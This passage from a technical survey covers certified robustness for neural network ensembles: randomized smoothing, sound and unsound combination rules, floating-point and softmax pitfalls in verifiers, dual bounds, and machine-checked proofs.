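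*Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certificates and security, describes the other concession: the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. If the clinic in the opening example runs its original ensemble without noise, a smoothing certificate gives no protection against the invisible change. To get the guarantee, the clinic would have to deploy the smoothed ensemble and accept any loss of accuracy from the noise.

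Using an ensemble also multiplies the computation. The standard procedure uses 100 noisy copies of the input for a prediction and 100,000 for a certificate, so an ensemble of five needs 500 network evaluations per prediction and 500,000 per certificate. To reduce the number of evaluations, Liu and colleagues evaluate the members in order of weight and stop once an early-exit condition holds.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification nearly tenfold by passing the noise through a locally linearised copy of the network to approximate the output distribution. The paper reports a certified accuracy of 76.1% on CIFAR-10 when the absolute changes to the input sum to at most 3, against 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. Such a large gain needs careful checking, since the result depends on how well the linearised copy matches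 the real network under noise.

### Which ensembles did best

Most published results on smoothed ensembles certify how often the ensemble picks a label under noise. That frequency only loosely constrains the ensemble's averaged probability. In a two-class problem, if the averaged probability of class 1 is 0.51 on every noisy copy of the input, the ensemble always picks class 1 and gets the largest possible certified radius, even though its smoothed probability is only 0.51.

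For label frequencies, averaging helps by steadying the margin from one noisy copy to the next. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, show that if each of $k$ equally weighted members has a margin with variance at most $v$, and each pair has covariance at most $c$, the average has variance at most

$$c + \frac{v-c}{k}.$$

Suppose each member's margin is normally distributed with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.2, and the margins of any two members have a correlation of 0.5. A single member then labels 84% of noisy copies of the input correctly, and an average of three members labels 89% correctly. With two classes and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, averaging increases the certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61.

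The largest covariance can't exceed the largest variance, because the covariance of two variables never exceeds the larger of their variances. The paper's warning that averaging can fail in that case therefore never applies. Averaging can still do worse than the best member when the other members are weaker, as one of the paper's results shows. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.5, the best single network had an average certified radius of 0.742. Three networks with the same training reached 0.772, and replacing two of them with networks from another training method raised this to 0.783. Replacing one with a network from a third method lowered it to 0.728, below the best single network.

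The paper also compares combination rules for two networks at noise 0.25:

| Rule | Average certified radius | Seconds per certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.554 | 8.9 |
| Equal average | 0.572 | 18.0 |
| Follow the member with the largest margin | 0.567 | 19.6 |
| Optimised weights | 0.576 | 26.3 |

Following the member with the largest margin is sound here, unlike in the cascades that Mangal and colleagues attacked, because smoothing treats the whole rule as one classifier. The certificate is more doubtful when the weights are optimised. The method calculates them from noisy copies of each image, and the running time suggests that it does this once per image and then keeps them fixed. If so, the certificate would not cover the ensemble as deployed, because a nearby image would get different weights. Optimising the weights gained only 0.004 over an equal average.

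*CEAR* tests ensembles of five and adds the geometric median as a way to combine the members' probabilities. The geometric median is the set of probabilities with the smallest total distance to those of the members, and it limits the influence of outlying members. The alternative is an average weighted by each member's certified accuracy on validation images. The members all train with the same noise level or each train with a different one. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with noise of 1.0.

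| Ensemble | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 23% | 11% | 6% |
| Weighted ensemble of Liu and colleagues (2020) | 26% | 16% | 9% |
| Same training noise, geometric median | 27% | 16% | 11% |
| Same training noise, weighted average | 26% | 15% | 8% |
| Varied training noise, geometric median | 29% | 18% | 12% |
| Varied training noise, weighted average | 30% | 20% | 15% |

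*CEAR* concludes that the median is best at small radii, where the ensemble is confident, and the weighted average is best at large ones. On CIFAR-10, the training noise explains the results better than the radius does. At every radius and noise level tested, the median was at least as good as the weighted average with the same training noise, and the weighted average was at least as good as the median with varied training noise. On MNIST, the radius did matter. With noise of 1.0 and the same training noise, the median beat the weighted average by 76% to 69% at radius 0.5 but lost by 42% to 49% at radius 1.25.

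On TinyImageNet, the weighted average with varied training noise usually did best, although a plain majority vote was better at some small radii. Small differences in that table mean little, because it shows a single network's certified accuracy rising from 7% to 9% as the radius grows from 0.4 to 0.5. That is impossible, since any image certified at 0.5 is also certified at 0.4.

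## Checking that a certificate is valid

Certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so the error in the TinyImageNet results above is easy to spot. Most faulty certificates look like valid ones, so a reviewer has to check which model the proof covers, whether the rule for combining members is sound, whether the arithmetic is reliable, and what the proved claim means. It makes sense to start with the model, because the other checks are pointless if the proof covers a model that nobody deployed.

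### Does the proof cover the deployed ensemble?

Kovács and colleagues studied whether an ensemble of five networks that classify digits keeps its label when one member fails. For each of five small architectures, they trained 17 networks on all ten digits and 28 "corrupted" networks on data that lacked three of the digits. They built 100 ensembles per architecture and replaced one member of each with a corrupted network. On ordinary test images, the replacement lowered accuracy by at most 0.16 percentage points, although it shrank the top class's average lead in probability by up to about 12%.

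These measurements are for averaged probabilities, but the proofs from Marabou are for summed logits. The two rules can choose different classes, as in the three-member example at the start, so the measurements and the proofs describe different ensembles.

For the proofs, Marabou searched all possible inputs, not only those near a test image, for one on which two versions of an ensemble disagree. The first task compared the intact ensemble with the corrupted one. The second compared the corrupted ensemble with the four members left after removing the corrupted member. The third compared the corrupted ensemble with a copy of itself, so the right answer was always "no disagreement". Each problem had a 20-minute limit. In most problems of the first two kinds, Marabou found an input that caused a disagreement, though these inputs were artificial. In some cases it proved that none exists. It ran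 out of memory on every problem from the two convolutional architectures. The larger of these led to problems with up to 130,000 ReLUs, compared with at most 384 for the other architectures.

A few answers were wrong. Marabou reported a disagreement when the two ensembles in fact gave the same label. Kovács and colleagues trace this to a tolerance. Marabou accepts only non-strict inequalities, so they encoded "class $j$ beats class $i$" as

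$$s'_i \le s'_j - 0.001,$$

where $s'$ stands for the second ensemble's summed logits. In the faulty cases, the scores differed by less than 0.001.

False alarms like these are easy to catch by running both ensembles on the reported input. The tolerance can also cause a more serious error, which the paper does not discuss. If a rival class leads by only 0.0005, the label has changed but the inequality doesn't hold, so Marabou can report that there is no disagreement. Its proof then shows only that no rival leads by 0.001 or more. Setting the tolerance to zero would count ties as disagreements and cause more false alarms, but a report of no disagreement would then rule out any change of label.

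A mismatch can also arise by accident. Verifiers usually read an exported copy of a network, and George and colleagues describe how export can lose parts of a program that didn't run while the export tool was recording it. Different padding or preprocessing can change the function without an error message. An ensemble adds more places for mistakes, such as the members' weights and temperatures. A quick test is to run a few hundred inputs through the deployed ensemble and the verified copy, and compare the averaged probabilities to several decimal places. Comparing labels is not enough, because a missing temperature leaves most of them unchanged.

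### Is the combination rule sound?

The cascades described earlier, which return the first certified answer, are the best-documented case of sound members combined by an unsound rule. This table gives the full counterexample of Mangal and colleagues, where $x$ and $x'$ lie within the certified radius of each other:

| | First member | Second member | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| At $x$ | Class 2, no certificate | Class 1, certified | Class 1, certified |
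| At $x'$ | Class 2, certified | Class 1, no certificate | Class 2, certified |

Neither member changes its label, so both members' certificates are true.

An attacker can ignore most members that agree with the cascade at $x$, because a sound certifier can't certify them for a different label nearby. The remaining targets are the members that disagree at $x$ and the last member, whose answer the cascade returns even without a certificate if all the others fail to be certified. For each target, the attack moves the input towards a point where that member answers with a different label. Computing certificates at every step is slow, so Mangal and colleagues mostly used the members' logits instead.

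The table shows the percentage of test images in four of their 15 experiments.

| Images, radius and network | Best member, certified | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1, small | 95.54 | 96.33 | 11.17 |
| MNIST, 0.3, small | 56.21 | 65.41 | 7.67 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, large | 52.65 | 64.87 | 58.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, large | 16.04 | 20.83 | 17.15 |

(The first row is the cascade whose claimed accuracy the paper's summary gives as 97%.)

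Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always below the certified accuracy of its best member. This holds in only 7 of their 15 experiments, including all five on MNIST under the maximum norm. But the attack can miss bad inputs, so the cascades may be less robust than measured. When the attack used real certificates instead of the stand-in, accuracy in the second row fell further, to 4.93%.

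A weighted vote of the members is a sound alternative, and in principle it can do better than any single member. Suppose each of three members is correct and certified on 50 of 100 images, and that for 75 of the images, exactly two members are correct and certified. The vote is then correct and certified on all 75.

For any other rule, the reviewer should check whether the choice of member or its weight depends on the input. If it does, the proof has to cover that dependence too.

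### Rounding and the order of additions

Most proofs assume exact real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so adding 1 to $2^{24}$ (16,777,216) has no effect. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such rounding errors to find inputs that disprove a complete verifier's robustness claims.

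*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests whether a verifier with looser bounds has enough slack to absorb the rounding. The test uses the certifier from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), which its developers proved correct with a program verifier. This certifier uses a Lipschitz constant and computes with exact fractions, but it assumes that the network also computes exactly.

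On three ordinary networks, Murray found certified inputs with a differently labelled neighbour, but only at radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. At the usual radii, a search among 8-bit images found none.

Murray then tampered with the MNIST network by adding a million to every unit in its last hidden layer and adjusting the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic, the two changes practically cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers leave rounding errors that can outweigh the real signal. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a Euclidean radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that got a different label. After making the same change on CIFAR-10, Murray refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. At normal radii, rounding is therefore unlikely to invalidate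 a certificate by accident, but an untrusted supplier of the weights could make it do so.

Murray's own certifier also requires the margin to exceed an upper bound on the rounding error across the whole region. This requirement lowers the share of MNIST images that are both correct and certified from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10, the share falls from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% if the certifier may use measurements from a more precise run of the network. With 64-bit numbers, the share did not fall for any of the models.

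Even the order of additions can change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. The order can depend on the hardware, the software and how many inputs the system processes at once. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid sums like this in a digit classifier so that its behaviour changed with the order. On one graphics processor setup, the classifier's accuracy was 98.11% when it processed images in batches of ten and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

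Szász and colleagues gave four such networks to ten verifier configurations, including several versions of β-CROWN. Every configuration missed at least two of the four hidden switches: the one that reacts to numerical precision and the one that reacts to a rare order of additions. That order never occurred in the deployments tested. A certificate should therefore specify the precision, software and hardware it covers.

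### Overflow in softmax

The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about $3.4\times10^{38}$, so $e^z$ overflows to infinity once $z$ exceeds about 88.7. If two logits are 100 and 90, the textbook softmax formula divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN ("not a number"), although the true probability of the first class is 0.99995. The usual remedy is to subtract the largest logit from every logit first, which doesn't change the probabilities. For a logit box, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi subtract the highest upper limit.

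NaN is dangerous in a checking program because every ordinary less-than or greater-than comparison with it is false. A program that rejects a certificate if its lower bound is less than 0.5 will accept one whose lower bound is NaN. It is safer to accept only if the bound is at least 0.5.

Subtracting the largest logit can cause underflow. In 32-bit arithmetic, $e^{-104}$ rounds to 0, which is a valid lower bound on a softmax probability but not a valid upper bound, because the probability is never zero. The general solution is outward rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

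Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi explain how to apply outward rounding to their method, but their published results use ordinary arithmetic, which they acknowledge is not a proof. As a partial check, they looked for very small margins among 500 clothing images. Their combined method certified 70 of the images, all with proved margins above 0.0001, so a tiny rounding error would not have changed the outcome.

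### Why a solver's answer may not be a bound

To prove that a probability never exceeds some limit, a verifier maximises it over a relaxed problem. If the solver stops early, it returns a point it has found and the value at that point. Like the result of an attack, this value can be below the true maximum, so it is not an upper bound. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adds that floating-point solvers may return points that violate the constraints.

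The two-member example with logit differences $1+x$ and $1-x$ shows what can go wrong. Tangents give two constraints on the members' probabilities:

$$p^A - 0.197\,x \le 0.7311, \qquad p^B + 0.197\,x \le 0.7311.$$

Suppose the solver stops at $x = 0$, $p^A = 0.72$ and $p^B = 0.73$, where the average is 0.725. All the constraints hold, but 0.725 is not an upper bound, because the real ensemble's probability at $x = 0$ is 0.73106. (For the same reason, the constant on the right has to be 0.7311. Rounding it to 0.731 would make the constraints false.)

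A valid bound comes from the dual problem, which assigns a nonnegative multiplier to each constraint. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the rule for linear constraints $Av \le b$ and an objective $g^\top v$. If $\lambda \ge 0$ and $\lambda^\top A = g^\top$, then

$$g^\top v = \lambda^\top A v \le \lambda^\top b$$

for every $v$ that satisfies the constraints. In the example, multipliers of 0.5 and 0.5 cancel $x$ and prove that the average is at most 0.7311. A reviewer can check this with exact fractions and needs no trust in the solver.

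Multipliers from a solver usually satisfy the equation only approximately. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) corrects the bound by adding the largest error in the equation times a limit on the sum of the variables' absolute values. If the multipliers are 0.5001 and 0.4999, the largest error is 0.0001. The two probabilities and $x$ each have absolute value at most 1, so the correction is at most 0.0003 and the bound becomes 0.7314. The full correction also covers rounding in $A$, $b$ and $g$.

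Like the multiplier methods described earlier, the dual solvers in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) give valid bounds no matter when they stop. Wei and colleagues computed their ensemble bounds with a general-purpose convex solver, so anyone relying on one of those bounds should ask for a valid dual value.

### Machine-checked proofs

A modern verifier is too large and complicated to prove correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the alternative, in which the verifier produces evidence for each answer and a much simpler program, the proof checker, tests it. The checker must also be reliable, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker itself uses floating-point arithmetic. A later checker avoids floating-point arithmetic and has been proved correct.

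TorchLean, George and colleagues' system, puts the network, the bounds and the checker into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. An outside program can supply CROWN bounds for each layer. Lean then repeats the calculation and accepts the certificate only if the bounds match and the final claim follows. In one experiment, a linear classifier for 8-by-8-pixel digits labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318, in about 0.03 milliseconds per image.

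TorchLean's guarantees are about the network as defined in Lean. George and colleagues state that they assume the graphics processor code and the computer's own floating-point arithmetic are correct. They describe their tests on 30 MNIST problems as verified in Lean, but the tests used Lean's fast built-in numbers, which can't be reasoned about in Lean's logic. TorchLean also has an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, but it is slow. One stage of an experiment on a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with this model and 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python.

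"Formally verified" can therefore mean different things. Murray proved the theory behind the new certifier in Rocq, another proof language, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The earlier certifier was a verified program, yet it issued false certificates because it assumed that the network computes with exact arithmetic. A reviewer should read the theorem's assumptions as well as its conclusion.

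### What a valid certificate means

A label with a valid certificate can still be wrong, as in the example of the malignant lesion. In Murray's experiments, 46.12% of the CIFAR-10 test images had a certificate in exact arithmetic, but only 35.95% had both a certificate and the right label, so about 22% of the certified labels were wrong. On HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, the figure was 24%.

A certificate also doesn't show that a probability is calibrated. An ensemble that gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 at every input can be certified at any radius because its output never changes. If class 1 is correct for only 60% of inputs, the ensemble is badly overconfident despite the certificate.

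The region can also be smaller than its radius suggests. Murray converted a Euclidean radius of 0.141 on CIFAR-10 into a maximum-norm radius of 0.00254 to compare the new certifier with a tool for the maximum norm. The converted radius is about two thirds of one brightness level, so the only 8-bit image in the maximum-norm region is the original. The Euclidean ball does contain other images, since it allows a single colour value to change by up to 35 levels.

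A failed proof doesn't show that a bad input exists. Attacks on the CIFAR-10 network succeeded for at least 33.4% of the test images, and another 46.12% had a certificate. For the remaining 20.5%, whether a bad input exists is unknown. How many proofs fail also depends on the method. On the 30 MNIST problems, interval bounds in TorchLean proved none of the claims and CROWN proved 6, while an outside program running α-CROWN proved 13.
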